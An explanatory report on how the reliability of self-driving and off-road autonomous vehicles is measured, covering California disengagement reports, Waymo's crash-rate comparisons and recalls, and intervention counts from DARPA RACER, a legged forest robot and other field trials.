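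This still doesn't show that Zoox's cars are more reliable. The California DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies, and they leave out most of Waymo's driving. The California State Assembly puts Waymo's total at 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Waymo may use its test permits mainly for new software and unfamiliar areas. If so, its disengagement figure would understate the reliability of its commercial fleet, for which crash rates are a better guide.

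### What changed at Nuro

Nuro's distance between disengagements fell by more than two-thirds in a year. The change is far too large to be due to chance, and Nuro does not seem to have explained it publicly.

In September 2024, Nuro (2024) announced that it would license its driving system to carmakers and ride services, and extend it from delivery vehicles to passenger vehicles. That led to a partnership with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, but the timing is wrong for Lucid's cars to explain the extra disengagements. Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025) reported in late October 2025 that people were still driving the Lucid test cars manually. Nuro says it began testing them autonomously on public roads in December, after the reporting year had ended.

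Harder roads are a more likely cause. In November 2024, just before the reporting year began, Nuro announced that it was expanding its driverless area in Mountain View and Palo Alto by 83%, measured in miles of road. Its operational design domain now included multi-lane roads at speeds of up to 35 miles per hour.

A change of roads could explain the whole drop even if the software stayed the same. Suppose that half of Nuro's 2025 test miles were on new kinds of road and that the cars still averaged 2,044 miles between disengagements on the old ones. An average of about 380 miles on the new roads would bring the overall average down to 646. Nuro may also have released worse software or started recording disengagements more strictly. These explanations can't be told apart from the public reports, which give neither the software release nor the miles driven on each type of road.

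### Did the miles cause the improvement?

The same uncertainty applies when the numbers improve, because a company could report a better figure with the same cars by moving its tests from city streets to quiet suburbs.

A company could also change what it counts as a disengagement, since The Robot Report noted that each company sets its own definition. Khan and colleagues describe an earlier study of California's reports from September 2014 to November 2018, which listed 159,840 disengagements. Two companies had filed about 147,000 of them and labelled every human takeover "operator takeover", so the study left both out of its analysis. If either company had begun reporting only the takeovers it considered necessary, and this had cut its disengagements by four-fifths, its cars would have appeared five times as reliable without having improved.

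Differences in funding make it even harder to compare companies. In the early reports, Waymo tested 49 cars and then 70, while most competitors tested five or fewer. A company that can run 70 cars can also afford more engineers, better sensors, more detailed maps and more simulation, which could improve its cars regardless of how far they drove on public roads. Companies also have more reason to test cars that are already reliable, so reliability may increase mileage as well as result from it.

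Where testing did help, the benefit came from repairing the faults it revealed. Banerjee and colleagues found that manufacturers with high disengagement rates tended to improve more over the same distance, which suggests that these manufacturers were fixing common, easy faults first. It's hard to see why mileage alone would help a poor car more than a good one.

The best evidence that testing and repair improved reliability is therefore the progress of individual companies over several years, particularly Waymo and Zoox. A 37-fold improvement is too large to attribute to easier roads without specific evidence, although a change in Zoox's reporting could account for some of it. The reports don't show how much of the improvement came from road testing rather than simulation, new sensors or better training methods.

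### Why a falling curve cannot support a safety claim

Zhao and colleagues accept that growth models are useful for planning. For instance, Waymo's Duane curve predicts about 64 disengagements in the half-million miles after the company's second report, which would help a manager decide how many engineers should investigate them. If the forecast is wrong by a third, some engineers have too much or too little work, but the same error in a safety claim could put people at risk.

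Their main objection is that disengagements do not measure danger reliably. Khan and colleagues found that drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements in the 2022 and 2023 reports, so the count depends heavily on human judgement. Some drivers take over only because the ride is uncomfortable. When neither the driver nor the car notices a hazard and luck prevents a crash, the log does not include the near miss.

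Human supervision also changes as cars improve. A driver who has not had to intervene for weeks may trust the car more and react more slowly, so disengagements could fall partly because drivers miss more hazards. Banerjee and colleagues found that drivers took longer to react as cumulative mileage grew, but the correlations were weak, at 0.19 for Waymo and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz.

Waymo's early accident record supports the objection. The company reported nine accidents in the period covered by its first report, or one per 47,000 miles, and 16 in the period covered by its second, or one per 40,000 miles. Over the same time, its distance between disengagements rose fourfold. If accidents had become rarer at the same pace, there would have been about three in the second period. Other drivers caused some of the accidents, and the numbers are small, but there is no sign of a fourfold improvement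 in safety. Zhao and colleagues also cite an earlier statistical study in which the accident rate of autonomous vehicles appeared constant over time.

Zhao and colleagues also worry that a disengagement target encourages companies to improve their disengagement figures rather than their cars. A safety driver who knows that the company publishes every takeover has a reason to hesitate before taking control.

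A falling curve can also hide the effect of a bad update or a change of roads. Anyone who assumed at the end of 2024 that Nuro would at least maintain its 2,044 miles would have been wrong, because the next year's figure was about a third of that.

A company could justify extrapolation only with sound evidence that every update makes hazardous failures rarer. Zhao and colleagues say that nobody has yet produced such evidence and that doing so may be infeasible. They suggest using a growth model's forecast only as a starting belief for conservative Bayesian inference.

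To do even that, the company would first have to remove unnecessary takeovers from its logs and add hazards that the driver missed. It would also have to show that the model's past predictions at 99% confidence had generally been correct, and researchers have rarely tested growth models at such high confidence levels.

### What replaces the disengagement report

California dropped the disengagement report in April 2026, so the 2025 figures are the last full year in the series. The California DMV says that stakeholders pressed for the change, arguing that companies were having to report routine events that had nothing to do with safety. A memo to manufacturers, California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), sets out which reports each kind of operation must now file:

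| Report | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | yes | yes | yes |
| Miles driven | monthly | monthly | quarterly |
| Takeovers after a system failure | monthly | no | quarterly, if a person must be ready to take over |
| Immobilisations | no | monthly | quarterly, if the car needs no such person |
| Hard braking | monthly | monthly | no |

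The memo set 26 August 2026 as the start of monthly reporting and 30 September as the deadline for the first quarterly report.

Companies must now report immobilisations and mileage in commercial service as well as in testing, which fills an important gap in the earlier rules. Hard braking is easier to define consistently than a disengagement. Braking counts as hard when the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

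That definition applies only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. SFMTA (2025), San Francisco's transport agency, objected to the draft rules because the city has virtually no such roads, although it has had more autonomous driving than anywhere else in California. The agency also asked for mileage by county and large city, because a statewide total makes it hard to compare safety across driving environments. It warned that a company might not count a car waiting for remote help as immobilised, even if the car blocked a street for half an hour.

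The new failure counts will not be comparable with the old disengagement counts, so analysts will have to start new growth curves. If a company reported 100 disengagements in 2025 and then 20 takeovers after system failures in 2026, nobody could tell how much of the drop came from better cars and how much from the narrower definition.

The state now requires light vehicles to drive 50,000 test miles in each phase, but it sets no maximum failure rate for those miles. At their 2025 rates, Nuro would have about 77 disengagements over that distance and Zoox about one. Both would meet the mileage requirement, so the difference would have to appear in the safety case.

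## Driverless fleets in service: crash rates and recalls

A driverless taxi has no safety driver to take over, so nobody can judge it by disengagements. The main evidence comes from crash reports and from recalls, in which a company formally tells the regulator that its vehicles have a safety defect. Most of the data that can be analysed concerns Waymo. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, explains that other companies do not publish how far their cars travel without a driver, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

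### Waymo's figures to June 2026

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from the reductions it publishes:

| Kind of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
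|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small count, and it could be low partly by chance. At 95% confidence, the expected number could be as high as nine, which would still be about 85% below the benchmark.

The benchmark starts with crashes that police recorded in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets and divides by the distance that people drove on those streets. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits someone after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers.

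Waymo then adjusts the human crash rate for location. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If the robotaxis do 70% of their driving downtown, the fair comparison is a human rate of 4.8. Waymo can't make a similar adjustment for time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages.

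For injury crashes only, Waymo also adjusts the benchmark to include crashes not reported to the police, which federal researchers estimate at 32% of the total. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction from 82% to 74%. The serious-injury and airbag figures aren't adjusted this way, so the case for a large reduction doesn't depend on it.

### The insurance institute's count

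The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), avoids the allowance. It used the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. The study then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, happened under manual driving or were not really crashes, such as a car struck by a parking-gate arm, which left 736.

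Three researchers read the account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. If no two of them agreed, all three discussed the case. They judged 22% of the incidents reportable or possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas would have had about 200 over the same distance, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

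The result depends heavily on this filter. The paper's percentages imply that Waymo reported about 350 driverless incidents, or seven per million miles, while human drivers had four police-reported crashes per million. Counting every incident would have made Waymo look worse than human drivers. But for the true rates to be equal, the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss more than 130 real crashes, which is hard to believe because most of the incidents were scrapes. They found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

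The two analyses disagree about individual cities:

| City | IIHS, police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo, injury crashes, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

IIHS notes that the Austin sample was relatively small because Waymo had only begun limited driverless operation there in 2024. The later figure, based on 21 million miles in Austin, is much more informative. For San Francisco, Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies over which crashes count as reportable may explain the weak result. Geography may also matter, because Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urbanised area, including suburbs, without weighting for the streets Waymo used most. If Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense centre, this comparison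 was less favourable to them than Waymo's own.

Both analyses also show which types of crashes remain. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against a benchmark of 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against a benchmark of 169. IIHS found that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

### Objections to the comparison

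The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cautioned that Waymo did not operate driverless cars on freeways during the IIHS study period, and that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Teoh and colleagues removed freeway crashes and miles from the human data, so the comparison is fair for surface streets but provides no evidence about freeways.

The other caveat is that robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its injury counts include pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Since airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, empty seats can't explain much of the difference in injury crashes.

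Streetsblog USA also considers the human standard far too low because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. If sober, attentive drivers crash half as often as average, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be 64% compared with them. Waymo says it can't calculate these drivers' crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. As a partial substitute, it cites insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. The second comparison accounts for the advantage of newer cars, but neither compares Waymo with only sober, attentive drivers.

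The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, argues in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people should judge driverless cars on millions of miles of consistent data rather than on one viral video. This is sound advice about crash rates, but every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so a single video may reveal a fault that thousands of cars share. Some failures also do not show up in crash rates. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Ambulance in Austin, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) records a car that obstructed an ambulance during an emergency response.

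### Why 271 million miles do not settle the question of deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to report a statistically significant result for fatal crashes. Its total mileage is almost exactly the 275 million miles that RAND calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers, but the similarity is misleading.

RAND's figure assumes a constant failure rate, but Waymo has accumulated its miles since 2020, across many software releases, several generations of hardware and five areas with different streets. The human death rate RAND uses covers all American roads, including freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city surface streets. Waymo's page also combines deaths with serious injuries, so it gives no separate count of deaths for the calculation.

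A single software release covers far fewer miles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo broadly deployed one release in mid-September 2025 and began replacing it on 5 November. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) puts the fleet's driving at two million miles a week, so the release covered perhaps 16 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would rule out only death rates at least 17 times the human rate. At the four million miles a week that Waymo later reported, one unchanged release would still need 16 months to reach 275 million miles.

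Sixteen million miles is enough to assess more common events such as injury crashes. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes at Waymo's benchmark rate, and Waymo's cars would have about 11 at their average rate. If a release had lost most of that advantage, the crash data would probably show it within weeks. Waymo pools data across releases because dividing it weakens the statistics, and it notes that researchers studying earlier safety technology did the same. That is a good reason to pool data on rare outcomes, but less so for injury crashes.

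### Whether the cars improved in service

The *Los Angeles Times* article "California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways" (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles was falling. Part of that fall may be due to a change in reporting rules. Teoh and colleagues point out that NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial incidents in June 2025, which would lower the rate even if the cars drove as before.

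That change affects injury crashes less, and they show little trend. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark at about 170 million miles, at 220 million (Waymo, 2026), and at 271 million. Because these figures are cumulative, the last 100 million miles must have had about the same relative rate as the first 170 million.

Waymo's reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% at 170 million miles to 95% at 271 million. Both percentages imply a total of about three serious crashes. If the rate had not changed, there would have been a 17% chance of no more serious crashes over the added miles, so this is only weak evidence of improvement. Waymo also added Atlanta to the comparison during this period, and keeping the rate steady in new places may itself have required better software. The effects of better software and new locations can't be separated using the published totals.

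### Five recalls in a year

A recall of self-driving software rarely takes cars off the road. Waymo, for example, owns its whole fleet and can update it remotely. NHTSA's files on these recalls list the defect as present in 100% of affected vehicles, because every car running the shared software has the same fault.

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on past stopped school buses | Software update |
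| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes | Limits by weather and place |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | No freeway driving, then a software update |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moving off after losing sight of a police officer | Software update |

Waymo is not the only company with recalls. Streetsblog San Francisco's *Headlines, December 23* (2025) lists one by Zoox.

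### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars also have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. According to the December 2025 recall file, a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

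Waymo's first known case came on 22 September, about a week after broad deployment. Its engineers noticed the events becoming more frequent, traced the cause in October and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. Police issued 12 citations, and no car hit anyone. The Austin school district, however, documented 19 violations. In one, according to a district letter quoted by NPR, a student was still in the road.

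More than 100 million earlier miles could not have exposed this fault, because the August release introduced it. More miles on that release would have helped, but a regression test with a stopped school bus could have found the problem before any passenger rode in the car. The season may matter too, since developers who test a release on public roads in July will encounter few school buses.

The August release may not account for every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the city's schools had recorded six cases since May, which suggests that some occurred before the release.

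The repair was also incomplete. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, because most of the incidents the agency had identified came after 17 November 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's response that it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the repair was much longer and the fleet was driving about twice as far each week. Most of the incidents could therefore have come after the repair even if the rate had dropped considerably.

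### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a large power cut disabled traffic signals in San Francisco, and Waymo cars blocked intersections, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The mayor asked the company to take its cars off the streets.

Ordinary driving does little to prepare a fleet for a power cut. Cars occasionally meet a broken signal, and one hesitant car at one junction is a nuisance, but a power cut can disable signals at many junctions at once, and the stopped cars then obstruct one another. Waymo's cars can ask a remote assistant for help in unusual situations, but a team large enough for scattered requests may be too small when they all arrive together. The usual statistics treat each mile as independent, so they would not reveal this danger however many miles the fleet drove. A staged or simulated blackout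 involving the whole fleet and its remote staff would have been a more useful test.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept the car away, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Two flash-flood warnings were in effect in the area that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*.

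The sensors detected the water, but the car misjudged whether it could cross. Off-road vehicles have to make this judgement of traversability all the time.

The recall file lists only this one event, which happened after more than 220 million driverless miles. Most of those miles could not have revealed the fault. Driving on dry roads in Phoenix, for example, does not test how a car responds to deep water, and San Antonio is not among the five areas in Waymo's published comparison. More driving in heavy rain on fast roads would have exposed it sooner, at some risk to the cars. Testing on a track with a flooded dip would have been safer and quicker, but only if the testers had anticipated the hazard.

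The same day, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to limit where its cars could drive when flooding was likely. NHTSA noted in its letter acknowledging the recall that a permanent remedy was still in development.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reported at the launch that a Waymo engineering director had said construction and police activity, which both later caused problems, can differ on freeways.

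NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events in which Waymo cars drove into construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's ability to recognise closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where work was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard.

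Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. Seven copies of the same software can easily make the same mistake at the cones on one day, which seven human drivers would be unlikely to do. The last six cars give a tester little more information about how often the software fails, but each one endangers road workers.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May, started installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips from 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when the software detected a possible zone.

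Longer freeway trials with safety drivers, deliberately routed past roadworks, might well have found the fault before launch. Driving on surface streets could not have exposed it, but the first recorded event came only five months after freeway service began.

The problem recurred after the repair. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reported that three cars entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic the next day. On 11 November, the California DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV cited the corrective actions already taken after similar incidents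 in May.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the new recall was based on eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. That is 11 incidents in under six weeks, compared with 13 in the first six months or so of freeway service. These counts don't establish that the June update made the cars worse, because Waymo expanded its service in August and nobody outside the company can calculate either rate without the number of freeway miles driven or roadworks passed. The incidents do show that the fault, or one very like it, remained after a repair that had passed Waymo's checks.

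### An officer's hand signal

The other November recall began with a collision on 8 May 2026. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the filing, a Waymo car stopped at the hand signal of an officer directing traffic. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with another vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces what appears to be the report of the same crash, which places it in Austin at 8 miles per hour, with no injuries.

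A person would remember the officer's instruction after losing sight of him or her, but the software apparently did not give it enough weight. The crash came from the kind of unusual combination Koopman expects in the long tail. More miles would eventually have produced the combination, but nobody could say when. A tester who already had a hand-signal scenario could have added a passing lorry to it in an afternoon.

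Waymo began updating the cars in mid-September, four months after the crash. It finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### When an ordinary road loses its structure

These failures happened on public roads, but in each case something that normally makes a road predictable no longer applied. Cones marked a different path from the painted lanes, the power cut switched off the signals, floodwater covered the surface, and the officer's hand signals took precedence over the usual right of way at the junction. Most of these changes last a few hours or less, and a stopped school bus changes the rules for perhaps a minute.

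The highway patrol manoeuvre of 6 November, known as a "traffic break", was another brief change. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across every lane so that nobody can pass while crews clear debris or a crash ahead. The lanes, signs and map still indicate an open freeway. The first time Hogan met a traffic break he was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind because a police car swerving with its lights on clearly meant that drivers should not overtake.

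Three of the five recalls began with a limit on where the cars could drive. Austin's school district also requested a limit, asking Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, and a NHTSA official asked the company whether it would do so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Such limits protect people while engineers look for a repair. They also improve the fleet's overall record without improving the software, because the cars no longer drive in the conditions that caused trouble.

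A limit also works only if the company knows in time where the hazard will be. Waymo can add planned roadworks to its maps, and weather warnings give some notice of floods. Even so, CBS News reports that in May, after setting its first flood limits, the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Traffic breaks come without warning, so only keeping the cars off freeways altogether was sure to avoid them.

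## Field trials off-road: how far vehicles go before a person must step in

When Waymo's cars had trouble with floods and roadworks, the company could keep them away from both while it worked on a fix. Off-road vehicles are meant to cross difficult ground, so in most trials a person follows the vehicle and steps in when it goes wrong. The number of interventions depends on the vehicle, but also on who chose the course, whether the developers had driven it before and which mistakes the testers counted.

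### Desert races and government-run trials

The best-known early trials were races in which nobody could help a vehicle along the way, so one that got stuck was out. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, held its first Grand Challenge in 2004 over 240 kilometres between Las Vegas and Los Angeles. No vehicle finished, and the best one travelled about 12 kilometres. According to *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018), the 2005 race covered 212 kilometres of desert between California and Nevada. Five vehicles completed the course that year.

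A vehicle needs to average about 300 kilometres between failures to have an even chance of finishing a 212-kilometre course. The 2005 race is weaker evidence about open country than that figure suggests, because DARPA gave the teams the route as a dense list of waypoints and much of it followed dirt roads and tracks. The vehicles had to stay on the route and avoid obstacles, but not find a way across unmarked ground.

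In two government programmes of the same period, DARPA's PerceptOR and the Army's Demo III, independent testers chose the terrain. This matters because a team that picks its own course tends to avoid places where it expects the vehicle to fail and can tune the software to that course beforehand.

### RACER: long distances, but no published counts

Carnegie Mellon University's *Pushing Limits of Off-Road Autonomy in DARPA's RACER Program* (2022) names PerceptOR as a forerunner of RACER, DARPA's recent off-road programme. The paper describes an all-terrain vehicle crossing a field of high grass at speed while avoiding trees, ditches and lakes.

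Speed was RACER's main aim. DARPA's call for proposals, *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* (2020), said that earlier military systems averaged no more than 2.5 metres per second, or 9 kilometres per hour, on complex off-road ground. RACER's manager, Stuart Young, told AFCEA, a military communications association, that a tank averages about 28 kilometres per hour.

DARPA also set targets for interventions. In the first phase, vehicles were to average 18 kilometres per hour with at most one intervention every 2 kilometres. In the second phase, the targets rose to 29 kilometres per hour and 10 kilometres between interventions. Teams could use a coarse map but not maps from their own earlier runs.

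DARPA (2022) reported on the first experiment, DARPA's *RACER’s off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) on the third, and DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) on the fourth:

| Experiment | Ground | Autonomous runs | Total distance | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, spring 2022 | Six courses at Fort Irwin, in the Mojave Desert | More than 40 | About 130 km | Just under 32 km/h |
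| 3, March 2023 | Fort Irwin again | More than 55 | 396 km | About 40 km/h |
| 4, late 2023 | Army training areas in Texas | More than 30 | Over 240 km | 48 km/h |

None of these reports gives the number of interventions. Young said that the third experiment combined higher speeds with less interaction with the vehicles, but a team could have met the first-phase target and still intervened often. At one intervention every 2 kilometres, a team would have intervened 198 times over the 396 kilometres. The vehicles averaged 16 kilometres per hour, nearly twice the speed of the earlier systems but slightly below the target speed.

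The Texas experiment was the best test on unfamiliar ground. Neither team had driven there, seen sensor data from the area, or had a practice run before the official courses. The terrain included thick vegetation, obstructed ditches and creek crossings. DARPA reports equivalent results at night. However, the teams could improve their software during the experiment, so the runs did not test one fixed version.

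DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes two Army trials from autumn 2025. In October, engineers at Fort Hood, Texas, paired a tracked RACER vehicle with a rocket-fired charge that clears a path through a minefield. In November, a cavalry regiment at Fort Irwin sent smaller RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during a mock battle. DARPA says the vehicles crossed complex terrain "without human intervention" in that autumn's tests, but it gives no distances or counts.

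That description could fit vehicles of very different reliability. Young says that human scouts might otherwise go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory. A vehicle that only just met RACER's second-phase target would complete 15 kilometres without help 22% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, it would have to average about 140 kilometres between interventions.

Young also says that developers can now retrain the software for new terrain in a day instead of weeks. This helps a unit that moves from desert to forest, but each retrained version needs new testing.

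### A legged robot in five forest campaigns

*Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues, 2025) includes intervention counts, which RACER's reports do not. The team used ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kilograms, to map trees for foresters in 16 missions between May 2023 and July 2024. An operator marked out a plot, and the robot walked back and forth across it, finding its own way around obstacles. A safety operator followed with a remote control and overrode the robot to prevent collisions or get it out of dead ends.

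Safety operators often gave several commands in quick succession, so Mattamala and colleagues merged all commands within a 10-second window into one intervention. They then averaged the lengths of the stretches that the robot walked by itself. A mission with two interventions has three such stretches, so this average is lower than autonomous distance divided by interventions. It also gives a mission with no interventions a mean equal to its own length. The table converts their results to the usual measure:

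| Campaign | Ground | Distance walked | Interventions | Mean distance between interventions | Mean time between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo, Finland, May 2023 | Conifers, mostly flat with little undergrowth; one boggy plot | 1,751 m | 26 | 62 m | 136 s |
| Wytham Woods, UK, October 2023 | Slope with little undergrowth | 215 m | 2 | 105 m | 205 s |
| Forest of Dean, UK, February 2024 | Flat oak plantation in winter | 665 m | 8 | 74 m | 144 s |
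| Wytham Woods, UK, June 2024 | Undergrowth about 50 cm tall | 761 m | 23 | 31 m | 88 s |
| Stein am Rhein, Switzerland, July 2024 | Mild slope, chosen for having less undergrowth | 728 m | 8 | 88 m | 258 s |
| All five | | 4,121 m | 67 | 57 m | 137 s |

In the two Wytham Woods campaigns, the robots walked more than three times as far between interventions on bare ground as in undergrowth. But two interventions are very few to base a rate on. The team also changed the robot model, the laser scanner and the walking controller between October and June, so the undergrowth may not account for all of the difference.

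The figures also depend on where the team chose to test. In June it could not return to the October plot because undergrowth about a metre high blocked the way, so it used an area near an access road. In Switzerland much of the forest was too dense for the robot, so the team looked for a clearer plot. A survey of a whole wood would therefore go worse than these averages suggest.

Most interventions lasted less than 20 seconds, or less than 5 metres of walking. They came in clusters, with the safety operator stepping in repeatedly during some parts of a mission and not at all during others. Mattamala and colleagues describe the gaps between interventions as following a Poisson distribution, which usually suggests random events at a steady average rate. However, the totals per mission vary more than a steady rate would predict. Three of the 16 missions had no interventions, when the overall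 rate would predict about one.

Clustering makes the 67 interventions weaker evidence than 67 independent ones would be. If they came from 22 difficult spots, with about three at each, the margin of error on the rate would be about 42% instead of 24%. The average would also be a poor guide for the person following the robot, who might do nothing for 150 metres and then have to step in three times within 20 metres.

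### Four ways of choosing a route over the same ground

In *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (July 2026), Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues kept the vehicle and courses the same and changed only the software that chose a general direction.

Many off-road vehicles build a detailed map of the ground nearby and plan within it. Beyond the edge of the map, the software has only the direction of the goal, so the vehicle can drive into a dead end that a person would have seen from the start. A camera captures terrain further away but does not measure distance well. Sivaprakasam and colleagues therefore trained a network to score each heading from a camera image by whether a good long route began in that direction.

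To produce the training examples, the researchers recorded how rough the ground was where a vehicle had driven. They matched those readings to satellite images to estimate roughness across the whole area. A planner then found routes from each recorded position to many distant goals. These routes taught the network about both branches of a fork, whereas a recording of a human driver shows only the branch the driver took.

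The researchers tested the network on a full-size all-terrain vehicle, which drove five courses of 250 to 400 metres each, more than 1,500 metres in total. They chose goals that the vehicle could not reach by driving straight ahead or following a trail. The operator intervened if the vehicle was about to enter dangerous ground or if it committed to a route from which it would have to double back, and then drove it to a point just past the wrong decision.

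| Software | Interventions | Mean distance between interventions | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby map only | 16 | 94 m | 504 s |
| Long Range Navigator, an earlier method trained on human driving | 8 | 188 m | 506 s |
| New network, trained on human driving only | 6 | 250 m | 519 s |
| New network, with planned routes added | 2 | 750 m | 326 s |

The drop from 16 interventions to two is too large to explain by chance. The drop from six to two is weaker evidence of improvement, because two equally good methods would produce a split at least that favourable to the new one about 14% of the time. Two interventions are also too few to estimate precisely the best method's average distance between interventions, which could be anywhere from about 200 metres to 6 kilometres.

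Fewer interventions did not always save time, which a team that reported only interventions would have missed. The methods with eight and six interventions took as long as the one with 16, even though the totals include time the operator spent correcting the vehicle.

### Team MARBLE's rehearsals

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge sent robots into tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves to look for objects such as backpacks, mobile phones and dummies representing survivors. A team scored a point for identifying an object and locating it to within 5 metres. Only one person, the supervisor, could communicate with the robots once they were inside. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes how Team MARBLE, from the University of Colorado, prepared for the contest and what happened in the final.

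The team came fourth in the tunnel event in August 2019. For the urban event six months later, it spread its effort over many long-term goals, validated them only partly and had a disappointing result. It had spent two or three weeks on full-scale rehearsals before each earlier event, but it spent two months on them before the final in September 2021, holding 13 rehearsals in a mine, a parking garage and several university buildings.

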